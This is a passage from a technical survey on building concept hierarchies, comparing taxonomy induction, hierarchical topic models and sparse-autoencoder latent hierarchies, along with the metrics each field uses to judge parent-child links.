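Some errors come from grammar. In "animals other than dogs, such as herons", a simple matcher takes the nearest noun and records herons as a kind of dog. Other links hold only in context. A matcher reading a cycling guide that warns of "hazards such as dogs" would record dogs as a kind of hazard.

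The bigger problem is sparsity. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2018) point out in *TaxoGen* that pattern methods can be very precise but find only pairs that some sentence states in the expected form. The most obvious links, such as a corgi being an animal, can be the hardest to find because writers rarely state them.

One remedy is to use more text. *OntoLearner* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Probase applied Hearst's patterns to 1.68 billion web pages and collected 2.7 million concepts, but considers such web-scale collections weakly structured. Another remedy is to learn the patterns from parsed sentences instead of writing them by hand. *BoostTaxo* (Ling, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an early system that did this and also used evidence about siblings. If a text lists "corgis, poodles and beagles" and the first two are known to be dogs, the third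 probably is too.

### Contexts within contexts

Methods that don't need explicit statements that one term is a kind of another often rely on the distributional inclusion hypothesis, under which a narrow term's contexts should be a subset of the broad term's, as *CoRel* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) summarises it. For example, both "corgi" and "dog" appear with "barked", but "dog" also appears in many contexts that don't suit "corgi", such as pulling a sled.

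Inclusion is rarely perfect, so a common score measures how much of it there is:

$$\text{inclusion}(c, p) = \frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{contexts of both}} w_c(k)}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{contexts of } c} w_c(k)}.$$

Here $w_c(k)$ measures how strongly the child term $c$ is associated with context $k$. Suppose "corgi" has four contexts: "___ barked" and "walk the ___" with weight 3 each, and "___ puppies" and "Pembroke ___" with weight 2 each. If "dog" appears in all but the last, the score is 8/10.

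This is the formula for weighted activation coverage, with contexts in place of inputs and association strengths in place of activations.

Unlike words, which can't share a slot in a sentence, two latents can fire on the same token. A writer who chooses "corgi" usually leaves out "dog", much as an absorbing corgi latent keeps the dog latent from firing. The inclusion test can still link the two words because "dog" appears in similar contexts in other sentences. Coverage compares latents token by token, so it doesn't detect the link. Comparing the contexts in which latents fire might recover some links that absorption hides, but it would also link siblings and other concepts that appear in similar contexts.

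Both tests favour frequent items as parents. Suppose a text uses "canine" 100 times and "car" 10,000 times, and each use has a 1% chance for "canine" and a 0.1% chance for "car" of occurring in a particular context where "corgi" appears. "Canine" then has a 63% chance of occurring in that context at least once, while "car" is almost certain to, so "car" looks like the better parent for "corgi". Frequency similarly helped the meaningless latent that covered most of its neighbours in a Tree SAE. Giving less weight to contexts that nearly every word shares helps, but it can count against words that really are general.

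Inclusion can also fail when the parent is correct. People write about walking a corgi or a dog, but not about walking a vertebrate. The name of a scientific category is often missing from the everyday contexts in which the animals in it are mentioned.

### Learning from known pairs

With a list of known is-a pairs, researchers can train a classifier to recognise new ones. A simple version joins the child's word vector $x$ to the candidate parent's vector $y$ and computes

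$$s(x, y) = u \cdot x + v \cdot y + b,$$

where $u$, $v$ and $b$ are learned. It accepts the pair if the score is above zero.

This classifier can't check whether the two words belong together, because it scores each word separately and adds the results. Consequently,

$$s(\text{corgi}, \text{dog}) + s(\text{gull}, \text{bird}) = s(\text{corgi}, \text{bird}) + s(\text{gull}, \text{dog}).$$

If it accepts both true pairs, the left side is positive, so at least one of the false pairs must also score above zero.

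More flexible classifiers can avoid this in principle. But *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) found that several supervised methods mostly learned which words are typical parents. The classifiers often accepted a typical parent such as "animal" even when it was paired with an unrelated word. They also performed worse on words that were absent from training. This failure, known as lexical memorisation, is another way for a method to prefer generic parents.

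CoRel tries to prevent memorisation by hiding the terms being compared. The user supplies a small seed taxonomy, and the system collects sentences that mention both a parent and its child, such as "We don't serve desserts today (except for ice cream)". It blanks out both terms and passes the sentence to BERT, an older language model. A small classifier then uses BERT's vectors for the two blanks to predict whether the first term is the parent, the second is, or neither is. The negative examples include sentences about siblings, so the classifier can't succeed just by spotting related terms.

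For a new pair, CoRel makes a prediction from each sentence that mentions both terms and keeps the confident predictions. With the paper's threshold, a prediction counts as confident if one answer gets about 80% of the probability and the other two split the rest equally. CoRel accepts a parent if more than 70% of the confident predictions support it.

The method still needs sentences that contain both terms, and hiding the terms also hides their meanings. In restaurant reviews, CoRel correctly put cake and pastries under dessert but also added sugar, which is an ingredient. It also put soy sauce under seafood, along with crab and oysters.

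### Shapes that encode generality

Some methods give every term a position or region in space instead of scoring each pair separately. They arrange these positions or regions so that the geometry shows which of two terms is broader.

**Order embeddings** compare vectors entry by entry. A term falls under another if each of its entries is at least as large as the other's corresponding entry. The vectors from the earlier geometry example satisfy this rule, with dog at $(2,0,0)$, corgi at $(2,1,0)$ and poodle at $(2,0,1)$. Corgi falls under dog, but dog doesn't fall under corgi because its second entry is too small. Neither breed falls under the other. The rule is transitive, because if corgi's entries are at least as large as dog's, and dog's are at least as large as animal's, then corgi's are at least as large as animal's.

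**Hyperbolic embeddings** usually put general terms near the centre of a disc and specific ones near the edge, so the term nearer the centre is the more general of a linked pair. In a tree, the path between two siblings passes through their parent. Hyperbolic distance approximates this because the direct route between two terms near the edge can be almost as long as the route through the centre. If corgi and poodle are both at radius 0.9, at a right angle to each other, the distance between them is about 5.2 and the route through the centre is 5.9. The direct route is 88% as long, compared with 71% in ordinary space.

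**Box embeddings** represent each term as a box-shaped region, as BoxTM does for topics. Dividing the overlap between the child's and parent's boxes by the volume of the child's box gives coverage again, measured with volumes instead of counts. BoxTM divides by the volume of the parent's box.

The geometry keeps the links consistent, but the training data determines what they mean. Positions learned from known is-a links can suggest missing ones, but nesting learned from co-occurrence may reflect only association, as it can in BoxTM. Huang and colleagues note that researchers have trained hyperbolic embeddings on large taxonomies taken from WordNet or Wikipedia, and that a user's small seed taxonomy isn't enough for such methods.

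Ordinary embeddings lack even this asymmetry. Babaei Giglou and colleagues examined part of the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of biological terms. True parent–child pairs had cosine similarities from 0.60 to 0.97, while some unrelated pairs scored above 0.8, so no cut-off can separate the two groups.

### From scored pairs to a tree

A list of likely pairs usually isn't a hierarchy. It may contain loops, several parents for one term, and shortcuts from corgi straight to animal. BoostTaxo shows how a recent system deals with these problems. It takes a list of terms and works in four steps:

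1. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, judges each possible pair using five templates derived from Hearst's patterns, such as "a corgi is a kind of dog". A pair gets one point for each yes. The system keeps the best candidate parents and adds terms with similar definitions.
2. A larger model, GPT-4o, compares the candidates, keeps the best three and gives each a score between 0 and 1.
3. The system removes unreliable pairs of links that point both ways. GPT-4o then sees how each candidate fits into the emerging hierarchy and can lower its score by up to half.
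4. An algorithm selects the tree with the highest total score.

The third step lowers the scores of candidate parents that are too general. One sign of this is high popularity, the share of all terms that have the candidate on their shortlist. Grandien and colleagues used a similar signal when they removed latents with too many children. Another sign is a plausible intermediate term. Suppose corgi scores 0.85 with animal as its parent and 0.80 with dog, while dog scores 0.90 with animal. The high scores linking corgi to dog and dog to animal suggest that animal is corgi's grandparent. If GPT-4o applies a 30% penalty to the direct link between corgi and animal, that link's score falls to about 0.60, and dog becomes the higher-scoring parent.

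This step helped most on computer science terms from DBLP, a database of publications. Without it, the trees contained about 2.2 times as many ancestor–descendant pairs as the reference trees, so the average term was about twice as deep as it should have been. With it, the ratio fell to about 1.4.

The last step uses the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which starts by giving each term its best parent. Near-synonyms can then form a loop, as in this invented example with animal as the root:

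| Term | Best parent | Score | Score under animal | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Hound | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Hound | Canine | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Canine | Dog | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The algorithm treats the loop as a single item, attaches it to the rest of the tree in the way that lowers the total least, and drops the link that this replaces. Here it moves canine under animal. The result is a valid tree with the highest possible total. But removing loops doesn't guarantee that the remaining links are correct, and this tree places dogs under hounds, although a hound is a kind of dog.

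A tree needs no transitive reduction, because each term has only one parent. Methods that allow several parents have to remove loops first and then delete shortcuts, which are direct links already implied by a longer path. Deleting shortcuts can't restore a missing link. If a method misses the link from animal to dog, the direct link from animal to corgi stays, even if the method found the link from dog to corgi.

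### Where taxonomies meet topic models

Most of these methods treat each term as a separate concept, so "information retrieval" and its abbreviation "IR" can become two nodes. TaxoGen and CoRel instead make each node a group of related terms, as in a topic model.

TaxoGen starts with all the terms in one group and repeatedly splits each group into five by clustering word vectors. A broad term such as "animal" fits none of the subgroups well, so it should stay with the parent. To find such terms, Zhang and colleagues score how well term $t$ represents subgroup $k$:

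$$r(t,k) = \sqrt{\text{popularity}(t,k) \times \text{concentration}(t,k)}.$$

Popularity rises with the term's frequency in the subgroup's documents. Concentration measures how much more relevant the term is to this subgroup than to its siblings. In a collection about dogs, birds and fish, "animal" might have a popularity of 0.50 and a concentration of 0.32 in the dog group, for a score of 0.40, while "corgi" might have a popularity of 0.33 and a concentration of 0.98, for a score of 0.57. If the threshold lies between these scores, the system moves "animal" back up to the parent and clusters the remaining terms again.

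Before splitting a group further, TaxoGen relearns the word vectors from that group's documents alone. In a general collection, "corgi" and "poodle" have nearly the same vector because both differ so much from everything else. In text only about dogs, their differences matter more.

Human judges accepted 78% of TaxoGen's parent–child links on computer science paper titles, compared with 27% of hLDA's. They accepted 56% of TaxoGen's links when it ran without the step that moves general terms up the hierarchy. Titles are hard for a topic model like hLDA because each one gives it only a few words to learn from. The gap between the two methods was smaller on longer abstracts about signal processing, where judges accepted 52% of TaxoGen's links and 38% of hLDA's.

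Some of the accepted links aren't is-a links. TaxoGen put web search under information retrieval and blog search under web search, which makes sense as a division of research areas. The clustering doesn't distinguish a kind from a part or a related subject. It also always creates five children, however many the subject has.

CoRel adds the missing relation test. A new subtopic has to belong to the parent's group of related terms and also pass the sentence classifier. Huang and colleagues report these F1 scores for the links:

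| Method | Computer science abstracts | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| hLDA | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| TaxoGen | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| CoRel | 0.66 | 0.63 |

CoRel had the advantage of a seed taxonomy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the relation test. The seed also determines which relation CoRel learns. If the examples are subfields, CoRel looks for subfields instead of kinds.

*TaxoCom* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2022) also starts from a partial hierarchy. Lee, Shen and colleagues argue that unsupervised topic taxonomies often look plausible but don't match the ones people design, and tend to miss minor topics. TaxoCom checks at each node whether some terms fit none of the known children. For example, if sports already has soccer and baseball as children, terms about hockey can form a new one.

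### Taxonomies from language models

A language model is trained on far more statements about corgis than any one collection contains, so researchers can ask it for links that are missing from their own text. Some methods prompt the model for the whole tree at once. Chain-of-Layer, a method from 2024, instead prompts the model to select the terms for each level from the top down, and uses a smaller model to filter out unlikely links.

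A language model's free-form answers can leave out terms, invent new ones or give a term two parents. *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues, 2026) describes TIGA, a system in which the model uses software tools to edit an explicit tree. The system records the reasons for each edit, and the model can revise its own written rules for organising the terms as it works.

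The table gives F1 scores on small taxonomies, where the system receives the terms and only has to arrange them. "Ancestors" counts indirect links too, so placing corgi directly under animal gets partial credit. The first three rows come from Ling and colleagues and the last from Limniatis and colleagues, so small differences between the two sources may reflect the setup.

| Method and model | WordNet, ancestors | WordNet, direct links | DBLP, ancestors | DBLP, direct links |
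|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair classifier, Llama-2-7B | 71.7 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| Chain-of-Layer, GPT-4o with five examples | 82.1 | 62.0 | 75.2 | 55.4 |
| BoostTaxo, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o | 82.8 | 63.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| TIGA, Gemma4-31b | 85.8 | 66.9 | 75.6 | 55.3 |

The models usually find the right branch but often choose the wrong direct parent. Ling and colleagues show examples in which BoostTaxo skipped a level, added an unnecessary one, put a term under its sibling, or chose the wrong branch. WordNet is also public, so the models have probably seen parts of the reference taxonomy during training.

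A final review by the model raised TIGA's score for direct links on WordNet from 66.9 to 74.3, but slightly lowered its scores on a collection of larger taxonomies. Editing one term at a time also takes many model calls. On those larger taxonomies, TIGA with GPT-5.4-mini made about 1,008 calls to build 18 trees, compared with 161 for Chain-of-Layer.

A more capable model doesn't always help. Limniatis and colleagues tried two newer models, GPT-5.6-luna and the stronger GPT-5.6-terra, on five taxonomies where TIGA had scored below Chain-of-Layer. Switching from luna to terra barely changed TIGA's score on the taxonomy of courses and lowered its scores on soups and prepared foods. Five taxonomies are too few to show a trend.

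The results are less encouraging when the model also has to choose the concepts. *TaxoBench* (2026) examined 1,000 model-generated taxonomies of research literature and found that 83.4% were structurally unbalanced and 77.5% lacked core branches that experts recognise. In *ReLTEx*, Ghamlouch and Alam (2026) found that unchecked additions to an existing taxonomy are often redundant or inconsistent with its levels, and they added a validation step to filter these out.

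A model's general knowledge may also not match a particular collection. *TaxoAdapt* (2025) compared Chain-of-Layer, which used only the model's knowledge, with a method that groups the papers in the collection and adjusts the tree to fit them. The method that used the papers did better on every measure.

### Rare and specialised terms

Babaei Giglou and colleagues tested 12 open models, the largest with 80 billion parameters, on 26 specialised and general hierarchies. For each term, a search model retrieved possible parents from the whole hierarchy by embedding similarity, and a language model then judged them. On the Gene Ontology, which has about 62,000 classes, F1 for is-a links was only 2% to 11%. The best score was 8.5% in agriculture and 42% in finance.

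Much of this failure comes from the search. In the Gene Ontology, the 15 terms closest to the query included only 23% of the true parents, and the language model can't choose a parent that the search left out. When asked to judge a small hand-picked set of Gene Ontology pairs, Qwen3-14B reached 78%, compared with 11% in the full test. The small set may have been easier, but the gap suggests that the model could recognise many of the links that the search missed.

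One fix is to have a language model suggest plausible parents before the search. Across all the hierarchies, this raised the share of true parents among the top 15 from 34% to 48% for the best ordinary search model.

Judging the pairs is still a problem. On the Gene Ontology sample, which also included other relations, Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted 159 pairs and wrongly rejected 4. On a materials science hierarchy, it wrongly accepted 6 and wrongly rejected 34. Making the model stricter would help on the Gene Ontology sample but hurt on the materials science hierarchy.

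Babaei Giglou and colleagues conclude that the structure of a hierarchy matters more than the size of the model. Their results support this only for the models they tested, which didn't include the much stronger proprietary models of 2026. Those models may have learned far more of the specialised terms.

### What a prompted taxonomy shows about activations

Taxonomy methods have an advantage over SAEs because they are given the concepts. BoostTaxo takes a list of names as input, so "dog" and "corgi" are already separate items, and it only has to decide how to connect them. An SAE has to find the concepts first, and if it merges dog and corgi into one atom, no method for choosing links can separate them.

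Researchers could label the latents and then use a taxonomy method to arrange the labels. This would place a latent labelled "corgi" under one labelled "dog" even if absorption kept the two from firing together. But the link would come from what the language model has learned about the words, so the method would assign it the same confidence even if the dog latent never fired on corgis.

For the same reason, a taxonomy that researchers extract by prompting shows what a model can output, but not how its activations are organised. A model can correctly answer "Is a corgi a dog?" by combining information over several layers after reading both words, even if its vector for "corgi" in a story doesn't contain the dog direction. Conversely, parent directions can be readable from a model's activations but barely used, as Sakata and colleagues found in Qwen3 14B.

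The neatness of an extracted tree is not evidence either, because the procedure can guarantee part of the structure, as it does with a gated SAE. BoostTaxo combines two models' answers with definitions from Wikipedia, and its last step returns a tree whatever the scores are.

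## What does each field's way of judging a hierarchy catch and miss?

A procedure can make almost any tree look tidy, so researchers in each field score the individual links. Topic modellers check whether the words of linked topics occur together, taxonomy researchers compare links with a reference taxonomy, and SAE researchers check whether latents fire together. These tests often give different results. For example, a link from dog to leash passes the topic-model and SAE tests because the two concepts tend to appear together, but fails the taxonomy test because a leash is not a kind of dog.

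### Topic coherence and diversity

Topic modellers usually start with coherence, which measures how strongly a topic's top words are associated in a large reference collection. The standard version is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\log p_{12} - \log p_1 - \log p_2}{-\log p_{12}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of short text windows, often ten words long, that contain the first and second word respectively, and $p_{12}$ is the share that contain both. NPMI is 1 for two words that never appear apart, 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and close to −1 for words that almost never appear together. A topic's coherence is the average NPMI over pairs of its top words.

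Singaravadivelan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both score links between topics with a cross-level form, which pairs each top word of the child with each top word of the parent. Singaravadivelan and colleagues leave out words that both topics contain, so that a child can't score well by repeating its parent's words. But if the two topics share nine of their ten top words, the score depends on a single pair.

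Cross-level NPMI can rank "leash" above "corgi" as a child of "dog". Suppose "dog" appears in 1% of windows, "leash" in 0.1% and "corgi" in 0.02%. Half of the "leash" windows also contain "dog", but only a fifth of the "corgi" windows do, because a writer often doesn't need to say "dog" after saying "corgi".

| Pair | Windows with both words | Compared with chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and leash | 0.05% | 50 times as often | 0.51 |
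| Dog and corgi | 0.004% | 20 times as often | 0.30 |

Diversity scores measure how little topics repeat each other. Singaravadivelan and colleagues divide the number of words that appear in exactly one sibling topic by the number of different words across all the siblings. Suppose sibling topics about corgis and poodles have five top words each and share "puppy" and "breed". Six of their eight different words belong to only one topic, so their diversity is 0.75. If a topic about railways replaced the poodle topic, diversity would rise to 1, although the hierarchy would be worse.

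Near-perfect diversity is therefore weak evidence of a good hierarchy. In the comparison by Singaravadivelan and colleagues, BoxTM scored at least 0.99 for diversity on all three collections, but its coherence on news stories was 0.002, which is about chance. Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in hLDA. On computer science abstracts, it scored 0.98 for sibling distinctiveness, but human judges confirmed only 19% of the ancestor–descendant pairs in its tree.

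Parent-child diversity compares a topic with its own parent in the same way. Wu and colleagues read it together with cross-level coherence, since a good child should be related to its parent without repeating it. They also want each child to be closer to its own parent than to other topics, which they call hierarchical affinity. They test this partly by measuring the diversity between each parent and the topics that are not its children. But most unrelated topics share few words, so this score is high even for bad trees. HyperMiner, the model that placed "game music" and "school" under a topic about armies, scored 0.95 on Wikipedia articles. Its cross-level coherence of −0.21 on the same articles revealed the problem.

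### When coherence and readers disagree

Coherence became popular because studies of older topic models, such as LDA, found that it agreed with human judgement. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, checked whether the agreement held for neural models. They surveyed 40 papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed better coherence, and found no systematic human evaluation in any of them.

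They then trained LDA and two neural models on Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics for each model on each collection. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each topic on each of two tasks. In one, they rated on a three-point scale how related the topic's words were. In the other, they looked for an intruder, a word added from a different topic.

One of the neural models, D-VAE, scored clearly highest on NPMI. In the human evaluations, D-VAE led on the intruder task but LDA led on the ratings. To measure how often automatic scores show a difference that human scores don't, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics at random and treated them as competing models. Depending on the task and collection, 31% to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI did not appear in the human scores. Even the best automatic score they tried had a false discovery rate of 19%.

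Part of the reason is that NPMI favours obscure words that always appear together. One topic consisted of abbreviations from company earnings tables, such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". Its NPMI was 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3. A topic about city government scored 0.09, although every rater found its intruder. Crowdworkers knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA but only 70% for D-VAE. Leaving out the unfamiliar cases improved D-VAE's human scores, so some of the disagreement arose because raters didn't know the words. The automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

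The human tasks can also miss valid topics. Only 23% of raters found the intruder in a topic with "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", though these words accurately describe property listings in the newspaper.

This study tested single topics, so the cross-level scores need separate validation. Results for TaxoGen suggest that a method with more coherent topics can still produce worse links. On signal processing abstracts, judges working with Zhang and colleagues accepted 38% of hLDA's links and 24% of those from plain hierarchical clustering. But the clustering method did better on topic coherence, with the same judges finding the intruder in 57% of its topics, compared with 27% of hLDA's.

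Automatic scores are still common. Singaravadivelan and colleagues (April 2026) replaced the human intruder test with the cosine similarity between a topic's words and a random added word. The methods' scores differed so little that the researchers concluded the result depended mostly on the encoder that supplied the vectors. Girrbach and Akata instead had a language model look for the intruder, which at least keeps the task the same as in the human test.

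### Scoring against an answer key

Taxonomy researchers usually compare links with a gold standard, a taxonomy that they treat as correct. Precision is the share of proposed links that are in the gold standard, and recall is the share of gold links that the method found. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct links}}{\text{proposed links} + \text{gold links}}.$$

Suppose the gold standard has six links: animal to dog and bird, dog to corgi and poodle, and bird to heron and gull. A method proposes five links. Four are correct, but the fifth puts poodle directly under animal, and gull is missing. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 8/11, or 0.73.

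The poodle link gets no credit, although a poodle is an animal. Ancestor-based scores give it credit by comparing all pairs in which one term lies anywhere above the other. The gold standard has ten such pairs, and the method produced seven, all correct, so its F1 rises to 0.82. The table adds two other proposals for the same terms.

| Proposed taxonomy | F1, direct links | F1, ancestors |
|---|---|---|
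| Poodle directly under animal, gull missing | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Every term directly under animal | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Bird under dog, all else correct | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The second proposal has almost no hierarchy, but its ancestor score is 0.75. The third classifies every heron as a dog, yet it has the highest score in both columns. It gets only one direct link wrong, and the three false ancestor pairs that result lower its ancestor score only slightly because it also finds all ten true ones. F1 gives every error of the same type equal weight, so it doesn't measure how damaging a mistake is.

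An incomplete gold standard can also lower a method's score for proposing a true link. Suppose the first method also proposes dog as the parent of beagle, which is true but absent from the gold standard. Four of its six links now match the gold standard, and its F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.67. If the gold standard had included the beagle link, F1 would have risen to 0.77.

The TExEval shared tasks of 2015 and 2016 were an attempt to deal with this. Teams built taxonomies from the same lists of terms. The organisers compared the results with gold standards and also had people assess links that the gold standards didn't contain.

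Huang and colleagues built their gold standard from human judgements. They showed evaluators every parent-child pair from all the competing methods and pooled the pairs that a majority accepted. On computer science abstracts, hLDA's recall was 0.58, nearly as high as CoRel's 0.61, but its F1 was low because so many of its links were wrong. The F1 score alone would not have shown that hLDA's weakness was precision rather than recall.

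Recall measured against a pool is only relative, though. If no method proposes the link from dog to beagle, missing it doesn't lower any method's recall. Adding a method can also enlarge the pool and lower the recall of the others.

Human judges also need a precise question. For TaxoGen, Zhang and colleagues showed at least three researchers the top five terms of a topic and of its proposed parent, and asked whether the pair was a valid parent-child relation. That wording suits a map of research areas, but it lets judges accept subfields and applications as well as kinds. Judges could reasonably accept "leash" under "dog" in a catalogue of pet supplies, so testing for an is-a link would require asking them whether every leash is a dog.

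### Three links, three tests

The example from the section on trained dictionaries had a dog latent, a corgi latent, a leash latent and latent X, which had no clear meaning and fired on a fifth of all tokens. The table applies one test from each field to three links between these latents. The topic score is the cross-level NPMI of the words that describe the latents, and a link passes if its score is well above chance. The gold standard is WordNet, and the threshold for coverage is 0.9.

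| Candidate link | True is-a link? | Topic score | Gold standard | Activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog over corgi | Yes | Passes (0.30) | Passes | Passes (0.95) |
| Dog over leash | No | Passes (0.51) | Fails | Passes (0.92) |
| Latent X over corgi | No | Fails (about 0) | Fails | Passes (0.98) |

Latent X fails the topic score because the words it fires on most would be common ones, which appear near "corgi" about as often as near other words. It also fails the gold standard because WordNet has no entry for it. An evaluator who ignored unnamed latents would drop this link instead of counting it as an error, which would make the dictionary look better than it is.

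Only the gold standard is right on all three, but it tests the latents' labels, not their behaviour. In the same example, absorption meant that the dog latent fired on only 15% of the inputs that activated the poodle latent. Dog over poodle would still pass the gold standard, and it would also pass a topic score if the two words often appear together. Of the three tests, only coverage would show that the dog latent misses most of the poodle inputs.

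However, coverage can't explain the gap. Low coverage could mean that the dictionary has absorbed the parent or that the two concepts are unrelated. A link in WordNet shows that they are related, and a probe can show whether the network represented the parent at all.

### Shuffled links and random networks

A simple control is to give each child a random parent and recompute the score. If the score barely changes, it wasn't measuring the links. Dog's coverage drops from 0.95 to 0 when its child changes from corgi to heron. Latent X covers nearly everything, so its coverage stays close to 0.98 with any child. Sibling diversity may even rise, as it did when railways replaced poodles. HiPACE used a control of this kind when it tested randomly assembled word families.

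As another control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge which highlighted tokens activated the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector.

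An SAE can find readable latents in a random network because the network turns the same token into similar vectors each time. It can find a latent for the token "corgi", for example, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the latents fired on more varied tokens in later layers.

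Is-a links should be less likely to appear in a model with random weights, because a dog latent has to fire on "corgi", "poodle" and "beagle", and nothing in such a model makes these tokens share a direction. Heap and colleagues didn't test this. One of their variants, which keeps the trained token vectors and randomises everything else, would be the stricter control for a hierarchy, because trained token vectors already group animal words together. Links that also appeared in this variant could come from the token vectors alone.

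Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and froze parts of the SAE instead. One baseline had random atoms that never changed. Another had random encoder directions, and in a third the atoms could move only slightly from their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on standard tests:

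| Test | Baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These tests can't show that an SAE has found the network's own concepts. But the baselines are only partly random. In the third one, each atom had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction perpendicular to the start. That is large, considering that the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the first-letter probe and still supplied the letter S. Even when the atoms are frozen, the encoder can learn when each one should fire. A coverage test on these baselines would show whether a random dictionary can also produce a plausible hierarchy.

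### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If a link is real, it should reappear when researchers train the SAE again from a different random start. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a score for how well two dictionaries agree. It pairs every atom $a_i$ in one with an atom $a'_j$ in the other, chooses the pairing $M$ with the highest total similarity, and averages over the $n$ pairs:

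$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\left|\cos(a_i, a'_j)\right|.$$

Earlier researchers had found that as few as 30% of latents overlapped between runs of a standard SAE. Song and colleagues reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, after choosing the training settings that gave the best agreement. Frequent latents matched much better than rare ones:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine with match |
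|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A link from dog to corgi can reappear only if both latents do. Child concepts are rarer than their parents, so the lower parts of a tree should be less reproducible.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that a latent is meaningful. A latent like X, which fires on 200,000 tokens per million, falls in the most consistent group. Agreement doesn't rule out absorption either. If two runs both merge dog into the corgi atom, the atoms match perfectly. If only one run does, its merged atom $d + c$ still has a cosine of 0.71 with the unmerged atom $c$. In the study by Song and colleagues, a language model compared descriptions of matched latents and gave pairs with a cosine above 0.58 an average similarity of 8.3 out of 10, so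 the score would count the merged and unmerged corgi latents as a good match.

Low agreement between runs doesn't prove failure either. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true directions. The atoms matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77, because the spare latents allowed several good ways to represent the same thing.

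PW-MCC compares latents one by one. To compare hierarchies, researchers would also need to build the graph separately for each run, match the latents across runs, and count how many links the runs share.

### Trees with a known answer

Artificial data lets researchers check a dictionary against the true features. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 independent features shared 100 dimensions, and some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three, including Matryoshka SAEs, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were frequent ones. If real networks behave the same way, an SAE will be much more likely to find "animal" than "corgi", and researchers won't be able to tell from its reconstruction score what is missing.

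That dataset had no hierarchy, but the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 10,752 parent-child links across its 128 trees. It compares each latent's firing with that of its closest true feature, so hard absorption should appear as low recall with high precision. For example, if a quarter of dogs are corgis and the dog latent doesn't fire on them but makes no other mistakes, its recall is 0.75 and its precision is 1.

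Its F1 would still be 0.86. Matryoshka SAEs averaged about 0.88 on this benchmark, so they could still have a good deal of absorption. The scores also count any activation above zero as firing, so they can't detect soft absorption, such as a dog latent that fires at 0.3 instead of 1.

Artificial trees also count any feature that fires only with its parent as a child, whatever it might mean. They can therefore show whether a dictionary preserves nested firing, but not whether it distinguishes kinds of dog from things that accompany dogs, such as leashes.

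Researchers can also use known trees to test the scores themselves. Chanin built an ideal SAE from the true features, and damaged ones with random weights or shuffled atoms, then checked existing quality scores on them. On real activations, the scores ranked very different SAEs in roughly similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.44. For similar SAEs the correlation was only 0.08, and on several scores the top-ranked SAE was different in each of three training runs. Researchers could test coverage and other link scores the same way, since the correct links are known.

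### Tests worth borrowing

SAE researchers could adopt taxonomy induction's practice of testing against held-out reference links. Wittenmayer and colleagues set their coverage threshold by looking at the resulting graphs, which makes it hard to tell how well the threshold works elsewhere. Researchers could instead choose the threshold using WordNet families such as vehicles and plants, then keep it fixed and report precision and recall on animals. The reference links should cover only concepts that the network represents, because otherwise the score would penalize the dictionary for concepts the network lacks.

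Pooled human judgements would help assess links that WordNet lacks. Researchers could collect links from several SAEs trained on the same activations, hide which latent is the supposed parent, and ask three people whether one concept is a kind of the other. Majority votes would give each SAE's precision, and its recall could be measured relative to the pool. CLIP's "tennis racket" under "tennis" would count as a useful association but not as an is-a link.

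Topic modellers could borrow the idea of checking individual inputs. If a document is about corgis, the dog topic should be active too. Some models pass this test by design, so it is uninformative for them. hLDA passes because it draws each document's topics from a single path through the tree. TraCo calculates a document's higher-level topics from its lower-level ones, so if the corgi topic has a 60% share and dog is its only parent, the dog topic gets at least 60%.

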